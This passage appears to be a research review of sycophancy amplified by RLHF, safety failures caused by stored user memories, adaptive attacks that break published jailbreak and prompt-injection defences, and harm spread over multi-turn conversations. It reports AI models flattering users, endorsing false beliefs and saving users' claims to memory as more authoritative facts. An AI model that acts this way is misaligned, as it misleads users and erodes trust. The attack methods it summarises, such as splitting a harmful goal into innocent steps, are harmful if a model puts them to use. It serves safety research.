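### When RLHF makes sycophancy worse

Sycophancy can also increase when the preferences come from paid annotators. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They consider messages in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that don't.

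Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over its agreeing replies and $M_0$ the average over its other replies. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(M_1-M_0)}{p\,M_1+(1-p)\,M_0}$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when $M_1>M_0$. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply has a reward 1 point higher than every other reply. With $\tau=1$, the trained model agrees 54% of the time, and with $\tau=0.5$ it agrees 76% of the time. If the starting model never agreed, the trained model wouldn't either.

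When training moves the model only slightly, what matters is whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward. That depends on how people choose between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]>0$$

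This is an average of log odds, so agreeing replies can win most comparisons without the learned reward favouring them. Suppose they have a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten pairs, but only a 1% chance in the tenth because the correction there is far better. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can still make agreement more common.

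The condition also suggests how several changes that each seem harmless could together cause a problem, as in OpenAI's account. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing replies 1 point lower than corrections on average, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in favour of agreement. After two changes, agreeing replies still score 0.2 points lower, and modest training makes the model less sycophantic. After the third, they score 0.2 points higher, and training starts to make the model more sycophantic.

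Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on quiz questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This is close to what one would expect, because the questions were grouped by which kind of reply scored higher, but it shows that the gap measured on replies written to order also applies to replies the model writes normally.

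Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Thumbs-up ratings come from users rating replies to their own messages. If the conjecture is right, replacing annotators' judgements with users' ratings would make the problem worse even if nobody is unusually vulnerable, but they didn't test this.

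### A penalty on agreement

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\!\Big(0,\;\tau\ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\Big)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only to messages that express a false belief. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the penalty is also 1, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Because a separate penalty for every message would be impractical, they also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ that keeps the average rate of agreement at its starting level.

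They didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several replies, but they leave open how much of RLHF's benefit their smaller correction would preserve. The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had.

To apply it, developers need a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Both are feasible for quiz questions but harder when a user only hints at a belief, or when a reply encourages the user without endorsing a specific claim. The model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as models did with the judge's mistakes in the booking experiments. Many of the vulnerable users in the therapy experiments wanted permission to drink, gamble or steal, which a model can give without agreeing to anything false.

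## How stored knowledge of a user affects safety

Personal information can also change how a dialogue model behaves after training. Many assistants keep notes about each user and add some of them to the model's input with the user's latest message. OpenAI found that this kind of memory sometimes worsened the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. The notes don't change the model's weights, but they raise the question of whether safety training still works when a harmful request appears next to a friendly description of the person making it.

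### How an assistant stores and retrieves memories

In a survey, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, distinguish a compact profile $U$, such as a list of attributes or a paragraph about the person, from a memory $M$ built from past conversations. The reply to message $x$ is then

$$y=\mathrm{LLM}(x,U,M)$$

A profile is short enough to accompany every message. A memory usually isn't, so the system retrieves a few entries from it. Typically it turns the message and every entry into embeddings, $q$ and $h$, and picks the $k$ entries with the highest cosine similarity:

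$$\cos(q,h)=\frac{q\cdot h}{\|q\|\,\|h\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A system that retrieves the three highest-scoring memories returns three even when none is relevant, unless it also requires a minimum score.

Systems also differ in what they store. LDAgent keeps dated summaries of events. A-mem writes notes with keywords and tags, and links related notes. Mem0 extracts facts during the conversation and adds, updates or deletes entries. MemOS and MemU mostly return short statements about the user's habits and feelings.

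### Models use memories they don't need

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use retrieved memories. Its 1,700 test items, written from the long conversation histories of 20 users, check for three faults: mentioning personal details that the question doesn't call for, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with plain retrieval and 40.5 with MemU.

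Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because a model with no memories can't mention them out of place. The results on false statements are more informative. When users' questions contained a factual error, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81.0 without memory to 38.6 with plain retrieval.

The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after correcting for length. A stricter similarity cut-off would only partly help. If a vegetarian asks what to cook for a friend who loves steak, memories about the user's diet closely match the question but shouldn't determine the answer. On such misleading questions, the memories that MemU retrieved had an average similarity of about 80%.

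Hu and colleagues tried prompts that told the model to check whether each memory was relevant, and methods that compressed the memories. The most effective approaches raised scores by up to 20.0% but often made the model worse at remembering its users.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles and retrieved memories, separately and together, on 13 models. Personal context worsened scores for irrelevant references by an average of 45.9% and for sycophancy by 61.7%. Profiles reduced accuracy on reasoning questions the most.

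### Harmless memories beside harmful requests

An irrelevant memory is a nuisance when a user asks about cooking, but it can be dangerous when the request is harmful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes a failure it calls intent legitimation, in which true and harmless facts about a user lead the model to read a harmful request as innocent. In the paper's example, nobody has planted a memory or disguised the request, but the model mistakes a dangerous request for a question about campfires because the user has often talked about hiking.

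PS-Bench gives models 750 harmful requests, with and without the histories of ten users. The requests come mostly from existing safety tests and range from insults to fraud and self-harm. When memory is on, the system retrieves three memory entries per request. A classifier labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and it agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 replies. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent.

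| Model | No memory | LDAgent | A-mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 28.7 |

Memory raised attack success in all 25 combinations. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%, though the largest figure partly reflects DeepSeek's low starting rate.

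Attacks succeeded more often when the model had more personal information about the user. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the attack success rate was 25.1% with one retrieved memory and 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS. These are increases of 5.6 and 6.7 percentage points, though Guo and colleagues describe them as about 7%. With MemOS, the success rate for self-harm requests rose from 21.8% to 33.0%.

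The researchers also gave each user five extra conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or depression. They report that harmful requests succeeded mainly when their subject matched the theme. However, the overall success rate hardly changed. For GPT-4o with LDAgent, it averaged 31.5% with the original histories and 31.0% with the extra conversations, across the seven categories other than privacy.

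In a harder version of the test, another model wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit each user's life. Without memory, Qwen3 235B answered about 11% of these harmfully, much like the ordinary requests. With memory, the average was 25%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ones. With MemOS, the rate was highest for Deborah, a user who has lost close relatives and depends on the assistant emotionally. Her rate rose from 15.8% without memory to 40.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are more at risk. But the rate for another user, James, rose slightly more, from 12.2% to 38.6%, and ten users are too few to settle the question.

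The paper supports its explanation by showing that memories move Qwen3 8B's activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. Adding any harmless text might do the same, so this is weak evidence that the model treats the user's history as justifying the request.

### Whether vaguer memories are safer

Attack success rose least with Mem0 on four of the five models. Guo and colleagues conclude that abstract memories weaken safety less than detailed ones, presumably because a vague note gives the model less reason to interpret a harmful request as innocent.

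Abstraction is a doubtful explanation for why Mem0 did less damage, because an appendix describes the memories from MemOS and MemU as abstract, yet both systems did worse than Mem0 on those four models. Mem0 may have done less damage because it retrieved so little of use. When Hu and colleagues tested how well each system remembered its users, Mem0 scored 6.1 and MemOS scored 77.9. In OP-Bench, the systems that summarise users also did worse than plain retrieval of past dialogue.

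### What a reminder recovered

Guo and colleagues propose a fix that uses two extra prompts, one to pick out memories that could make the request look acceptable and one to write a short reminder not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. On GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-mem.

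The rate without memory was 23.1%, so the first two systems ended up safer than a model without stored knowledge of the user. The reminder must therefore do more than cancel the effect of memory, and probably works partly as a general safety warning. Measuring this general effect would require giving the same reminder to the model without memories.

The fix also has drawbacks. A-mem's score on a test of remembering users fell from 30.0 to 21.2, while the other two systems' scores hardly changed. The instructions for writing the reminder treat expressions of hopelessness or distress as grounds for refusal. Someone who tells an assistant they feel hopeless needs a response, and a refusal could make things worse. PS-Bench counts only harmful replies, so it can't detect this problem.

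### Personal context and agreement

Stored information also makes models more likely to take the user's side. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without these conversations as context, and a judge model checked whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user.

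A memory profile of the user raised agreement with that user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles, but it agreed 25% more when given the user's conversations and 15% more even when given synthetic conversations that didn't come from any user. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with profiles or conversations, although a study with 38 users could miss a small effect. In a separate test on political explanations, replies moved towards the user's views only when the model could infer them.

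In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to invented users, each with a claim labelled in advance as false, disputed or unverifiable, and tested 14 models on them. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with when the models had no personal context. The long conversations are about 32,000 tokens.

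| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile, one paragraph | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |

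The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o-mini). Another user's profile and a long technical conversation had no such effect, so extra text alone can't explain the increase. PS-Bench would be easier to interpret with similar controls. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the user's profile from the message, perhaps because the profile was further away or the conversation already contained much of the same information.

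These messages were written to draw agreement from one particular user, so the 6.97 points measure how sensitive the models are in a difficult test. The increase in ordinary use could be much smaller.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked whether human preference data trains models to agree. They compared how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of a pair with how often it was the less agreeable, using three public datasets. The more agreeable reply was preferred more often in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from claims that deserved agreement.

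This weakens the simple claim that people reward flattery, but the averages combine some very different results. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, preferences in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Optimisation can also amplify a small bias, and the researchers didn't train a model on these datasets to test for this.

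### Claims that an agent writes into its own memory

A profile is usually built from earlier conversations, so an assistant that gives in to a user once may store what it agreed to. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and favours a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent recommends cataloguing every item under Sentimental Archiving.

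Researchers built a benchmark of 1,600 tasks and ran it with 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, the user makes a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any notes the agent has written, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't.

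That comparison overstates the effect of the note, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. The difference falls from 32.5 points to 28.4 when comparing runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when comparing runs with the same model and framework, which is still a large effect. Saved claims also influenced answers on other subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without.

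Agents often changed a user's claim when they wrote it in a note. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a fact. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. An agent that reads the note in a later chat can't correct for this because it doesn't see the original conversation.

Newer models fail much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, the rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

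Mao and colleagues tested four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user retracted the claim in conversation, the failure rate on the same subject fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% with Hermes-Agent. Asking the agent to edit the note lowered it to 30.3%, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8%.

The fourth remedy, a strong instruction not to save such claims, cut the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2% and overall failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. Saving fewer notes should account for only about two of those six points, because runs without a saved note failed 30.0% of the time, which implies a failure rate of about 53% for runs with one. The instruction probably also made the remaining notes more cautiously worded, since fewer of them overstated the claim.

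### When context protects and when it harms

These results seem to contradict PENGUIN, where facts about the user raised safety scores. Differences in what the context reveals explain much of the conflict. Suppose someone asks for a strict fasting plan. A note that they are recovering from an eating disorder reveals a vulnerability and gives the model a reason for caution, whereas a note that they are an experienced faster who knows the risks seems to justify complying.

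The same fact about a user can improve a model's response or make it harmful, depending on the request. Knowing that a user is depressed can improve advice about leaving a partner, but it can also make a model respond so sympathetically that it goes along with a request related to self-harm. The theme experiment in PS-Bench suggests that this happens.

The studies also measured different things. PENGUIN uses ordinary questions and scores replies partly on empathy and how well they fit the user, so its scores would barely register a model becoming more willing to help with fraud. PS-Bench mostly uses requests that a model should refuse from anyone, and its classifier detects replies that are harmful in themselves. It would miss a fasting plan that is dangerous only for the person asking. Giving a model the same profile could therefore raise its score on one test and lower it on the other.

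Finally, the source of the context matters. PENGUIN's researchers chose facts relevant to risk, whereas a memory system retrieves whatever resembles the message, and an agent may save a claim that the user invented or has since abandoned. Even an accurate description of the user's goals and opinions makes it easier for a model to agree with the user, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results show.

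### Training with profiles present

When safety training uses only requests without user profiles or memories, a model has to generalise to requests that come with them, and PS-Bench shows that the models it tested do this poorly. The obvious remedy is to add profiles and memories to the training data. Guo et al., Hu et al. and Mao et al. all tried prompts or changes to the memories instead, so how well such training would work is still unknown.

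For requests that are harmful whoever asks, the aim is easy to state. Let $c(x,u)$ be the probability of a harmful reply to message $x$ with information about user $u$ in view, and $c(x,\varnothing)$ the probability without it. Training could penalise

$$\max\big(0,\;c(x,u)-c(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

which is above zero only when the personal information makes a harmful reply more likely. Adversarial training could search for the harmless memories that raise this penalty most, as it now searches for wordings. The training data would also need harmless requests beside the same profiles, to limit over-refusal.

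The penalty wouldn't teach a model to protect someone with an eating disorder, because that requires the reply to change with the profile. Developers could pair the same request for a fasting plan with different profiles, rewarding an ordinary plan for a healthy adult and a gentler one for a person at risk. Training on only one kind of example might teach the model to ignore profiles or to defer to them.

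The judge's instructions also affect how often a model agrees inappropriately with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, or the opposite of that value. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some rewarded validating the user's views. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Still, a judge that rewards replies for being supportive and for suiting the user's profile could easily reward agreement on both counts.

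If a model writes the user's profile itself, its training also has to cover what it writes. Agents' notes sometimes omit who made a claim, and a reward for predicting the user's choices, like the one in PLUS, doesn't teach the model to record this.

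## Whether the gains hold with new attacks, long conversations and new users

After training, a model can be safer with the attacks, conversations and users in its developers' tests but still fail with others. Attackers may use methods unlike those in training, conversations may run longer than any the model trained on, and users may differ from the people, real or simulated, whose feedback shaped the model.

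The cleanest test would compare one model before and after training, changing only the attacks, the conversation length or the users, and measure how much of the improvement remains. Few researchers do this. Most test finished chatbots, so they can show that a harm remains but not how much worse it would be without the training.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Benchmarks such as HarmBench and WildJailbreak mostly use attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. For each one, they picked an approach that seemed likely to work, tuned it to the defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers mostly reported attack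 success rates near zero. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a judge model's mistakes don't explain the result.

Many of the 12 defences protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, rather than against users with harmful aims. Developers had trained three of the defended models on attacks. Of these, only Circuit Breakers targets harmful requests from users, and the adaptive attack against it succeeded on 100% of HarmBench. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, which targets prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Adding a separate classifier to catch attacks didn't work much better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers and 71% of the time against the other.

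Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They say adversarial training has made image classifiers robust only when an algorithm optimised the attacks during training, and only against the kind of attack it optimised. Self-RedTeam and the three later attacker–defender methods, none of which was among the 12 defences, create new attacks during training, so they might hold up better. But Data Sentinel, one of the defences that failed, also used a min-max objective, so that objective isn't enough if the search for attacks during training is too narrow.

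The results also change how to read a score on a fixed benchmark. Let $S(b)$ be the benchmark's attacks for harmful behaviour $b$, and $\mathcal{A}(b)$ all the attacks that someone could use. Then

$$\max_{x\in S(b)}P_\theta(\text{harm}\mid x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}(b)}P_\theta(\text{harm}\mid x)$$

because the best attack in a small set can't beat the best attack overall. A high attack success rate on a benchmark shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low one doesn't show that it is safe. Even the ranking of two models can reverse. Self-RedTeam's lower rates on HarmBench, for example, are evidence about those attacks and perhaps similar ones, not about an attacker who has studied the trained model.

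These defences can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their study counts a defence as broken even if it forces an attacker to use a day of computing time instead of a minute, yet such a defence would stop most casual users. They accept that classifiers can block simple attacks.

People were still better attackers than algorithms. Over 500 people took part in a red-teaming competition, and on a selected set of tests they collectively succeeded on all of them, compared with 69% for an automated search. Pooling the successes of 500 people gives them an advantage over one program, but a defender that has learned to resist an automated attacker has probably not faced the best attacks people can devise.

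*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines whether training text-scoring models against one kind of attack protects them against others. It covers reward models but not chatbots. Training against swapped words made the models more robust to other word swaps but didn't reliably help against inserted text. Training on small changes to embeddings didn't reliably help against inserted text either. Training against inserted text gave the clearest protection against it, and in reward models that protection carried over well to word swaps. Transfer therefore seems to depend on both the attack and the model, so developers would have to measure it each time.

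### One harmful goal, many messages

Most of the training covered so far uses single requests, so one way to test whether the gains hold in longer conversations is to spread a harmful goal over several messages. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built the HarmAmp benchmark to do this. They took harmful requests from existing safety tests, turned each into a plan of about four steps, and had a language model play a user who follows the plan and reacts to the assistant's replies. They compared the results with those from stating the whole goal in one message.

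They also trained a monitor, TrajSafe, to reduce the harm. The table shows the percentage of the 132 harmful test goals on which each assistant produced harmful content, and the percentage of 146 harmless conversations in which it refused unnecessarily.

| Assistant | Harm: one message | Harm: many messages | Harm: many messages, with TrajSafe | Over-refusal | Over-refusal with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
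| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 86.4 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8 | 42.4 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 15.1 |

A longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the increase. If each of four messages had the same independent 9.9% risk as the single request, Llama would have produced something harmful in 34% of conversations, not 86%. The rest probably comes from splitting up the goal, since each step looks more innocent than the whole. Because Guo and colleagues selected or rewrote goals to divide naturally into at least three stages, the increase would be smaller for goals that a single answer can satisfy.

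TrajSafe is a separate 3-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation and can give the assistant a private instruction before it replies. The instruction may tell the assistant to ask what the user intends, leave something out, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. The assistant's own weights don't change. Reinforcement learning trains the monitor with the reward

$$R=\tfrac12(1-h)+\tfrac12 s$$

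where $h$ is a classifier's harm score for the finished conversation, from 0 to 1, and $s$ rewards intervening the right amount. With a harmless user, $s$ is 1 if the monitor stays silent and at most 0.3 if it ever steps in. With a malicious user, $s$ is 0 if it never steps in and 1 if it does so once or twice, and each further intervention costs 0.3. A single needless interruption in a harmless five-turn conversation therefore lowers the reward from 1 to 0.62, assuming $h$ is 0.

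In all three assistants, the monitor reduced the harm rate to roughly its level for single messages and raised over-refusal by less than three percentage points. The strongest existing safety classifier reduced Llama's harm rate only to 29.6% and raised its over-refusal rate to 55.5%. During training, the monitor tries several interventions at the same point in a conversation and compares what follows. Without this branching, the harm rate with Llama was 20.5% instead of 9.9%.

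TrajSafe also did fairly well on a separate set of harmful tasks, AgentHarm. It removed 79% of the harm with Llama and 80% with Qwen, compared with 89% and 98% on HarmAmp. But the simulated users still followed step-by-step plans and didn't try to evade the monitor. Guo and colleagues expect that attackers may learn to do so, and the results against other classifiers support this expectation.

HarmAmp doesn't settle whether developers should add a monitor or train the assistant itself. Qwen3 4B scored 72.1% on the MMLU exam, 71.9% with TrajSafe, and 63.1% in a version trained with reinforcement learning for safety. That last score is a large drop, but the paper gives no harm rate for the retrained model on these conversations, so readers can't compare the drop with any reduction in harm.

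### Risk that grows with vulnerable users

Long conversations can also harm users who have no malicious aim. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, measured this with a system called SIM-VAIL. A language model played 30 users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, having a risky plan approved and relying emotionally on the chatbot. Each simulated user had three conversations, of up to ten turns, with each of nine chatbots. A judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

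Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Chatbots behaved significantly better with simulated users who had the same aims but no mental-health vulnerability. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.90. This is an incomplete check on the ranking because they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original judge.

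Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Some conversations escalated gradually, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and others recovered. The simulated user was instructed to plan messages likely to provoke a failure, so some of the increase may reflect its growing pressure. An ordinary vulnerable person wouldn't apply that pressure on purpose, though someone in a manic episode might well do so unintentionally.

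The researchers also tested whether one better reply would help. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns, but only by an estimated 0.4 points or so. Rewriting the user's preceding message to be calmer appears to have made a much larger difference to the chatbot's next reply. Training a model to answer well at the first sign of trouble should therefore help, but the model would have to keep answering well as the user keeps pushing.

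Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that reducing one harm could increase another, but they didn't test this. For example, a chatbot trained to show more empathy might give less help with dangerous plans but encourage more emotional dependence. In their data, most harms rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation across 13 ratings. The next factor, which accounted for 8.5%, separated dependence, avoidance and reassurance from stigma and open harm to others. Trade-offs are therefore possible, but differences between conversations can't show what happens when developers change a model. Testing that would require training a model to show more empathy and then measuring both kinds of harm.

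### Different dialects, ages and incomes

Most safety tests don't record who the user is, so some of the best evidence about different groups comes from ordinary tasks. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries used a GPT-4o shopping assistant to change orders and return goods. In the United States, the assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people.

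The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited by both race and dialect, so they can't isolate the effect of wording. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, not significantly different from those of young Americans. Everyone used English, so performance in other languages is untested. An assistant that misunderstands someone's request for a refund may also misunderstand their description of a medical problem, though a failed return is not itself a safety failure.

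In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) varied the age, sex and income of simulated people in crisis. They used GPT-5 to write 2,160 scenarios based on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to harms such as suicide, psychosis or anorexia. Four models, including GPT-5, then replied as each crisis developed. A judge model classed 37% of the rated replies as making the situation worse. The models tended to do worse with elderly people, and better with people on low or middle incomes than with the rich.

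These differences are hard to interpret. GPT-5 wrote different scenarios for each group, so those about elderly people may have been harder to handle. The judge also rated each reply without the preceding conversation, so it could miss the harm in a reply that seems kind on its own but confirms a delusion the user described earlier.

### Companion chatbots over several weeks

Real conversations avoid some of these problems. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from conversations with three systems. Users donated their conversations with two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. The other turns came from a study in which 110 participants talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

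A language model sorted users' messages into five kinds, such as distress about an event or distress from within, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or follow-up questions. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. This gives an estimated policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is the kind of message, $a$ the kind of reply, and $Q$ the long-run value of giving that reply. On conversations held back for testing, the estimates did about as well overall as smoothed counts of how often each kind of reply followed each kind of message. They describe what the chatbots did, not what their developers rewarded.

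GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika more often asked them questions. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. Their share of replies fell by an estimated 6.5 percentage points a week (about 20 points from the first week to the fourth) when an outside event had caused the distress, and by 8.3 points a week (about 25 points in total) when the distress came from within. With internal distress, replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back became more common, but pushback made up only 8% of that increase.

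Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement, which is possible. But a chatbot that remembers three earlier conversations also has less need to ask about someone's situation, and referring a person in distress to outside help may be the right thing to do. The mix of message types didn't change detectably over the weeks, though people may have disclosed more within each type. The study didn't measure whether users ended up better or worse off.

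Chu and colleagues stress that their comparisons between kinds of users are exploratory. When an outside event caused distress, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 points less often of people with high depression, anxiety and loneliness scores. When distress came from within, Replika asked high-risk users follow-up questions 26 points more often. It also gave 28 points more advice to users who felt strongly attached to it and were distressed by an event. None of these results passed the study's strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The five results that passed all concerned the effect of the conversation's subject. For example, Character.AI gave less advice in response to neutral messages when the conversation was personal than when it was about coding.

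These findings are a reason for caution about personalised training, which already has trouble predicting what new users prefer. If a chatbot learns to treat attached or depressed users differently, its developers need to check whether those users benefit.

### Crediting a particular training method

Improvement between versions is weak evidence that any particular training method caused it. The newer chatbots in SIM-VAIL differ from the older ones in many ways besides safety training. Companies often change several things at once in an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

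Researchers can attribute an improvement to one method only by comparing two models that differ only in that method. OpenAI made such a comparison for safe-completion training, but it ran the evaluation itself. Independent researchers can choose the test, but they can't retrain a company's model with one stage removed. They also may not be testing what the public uses. SIM-VAIL tested the chatbots through developers' interfaces, without the instructions, filters and stored memories that a consumer product may add. A company's figures for its product could therefore differ from SIM-VAIL's without either being wrong.

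The donated Character.AI and Replika conversations come from the real products, with whatever safeguards the companies had in place. But people chose which conversations to share, and the researchers couldn't see how users had configured their characters. Developers could fill much of this gap in the evidence by giving outside researchers access to pairs of models that differ in a single training stage.

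### When the user and the judge are both models

Simulated users let researchers test thousands of dangerous conversations without endangering anyone, but they don't behave like real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same kind of customer-service tasks that Seshadri and colleagues used. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and rated the assistant too highly, which made assistants look more successful than they were with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise finds that simulated users give too much positive feedback, which hides how well a chatbot handles an unhappy user. A simulator trained on real messages behaved more like people but was still poor at ending conversations at the right point.

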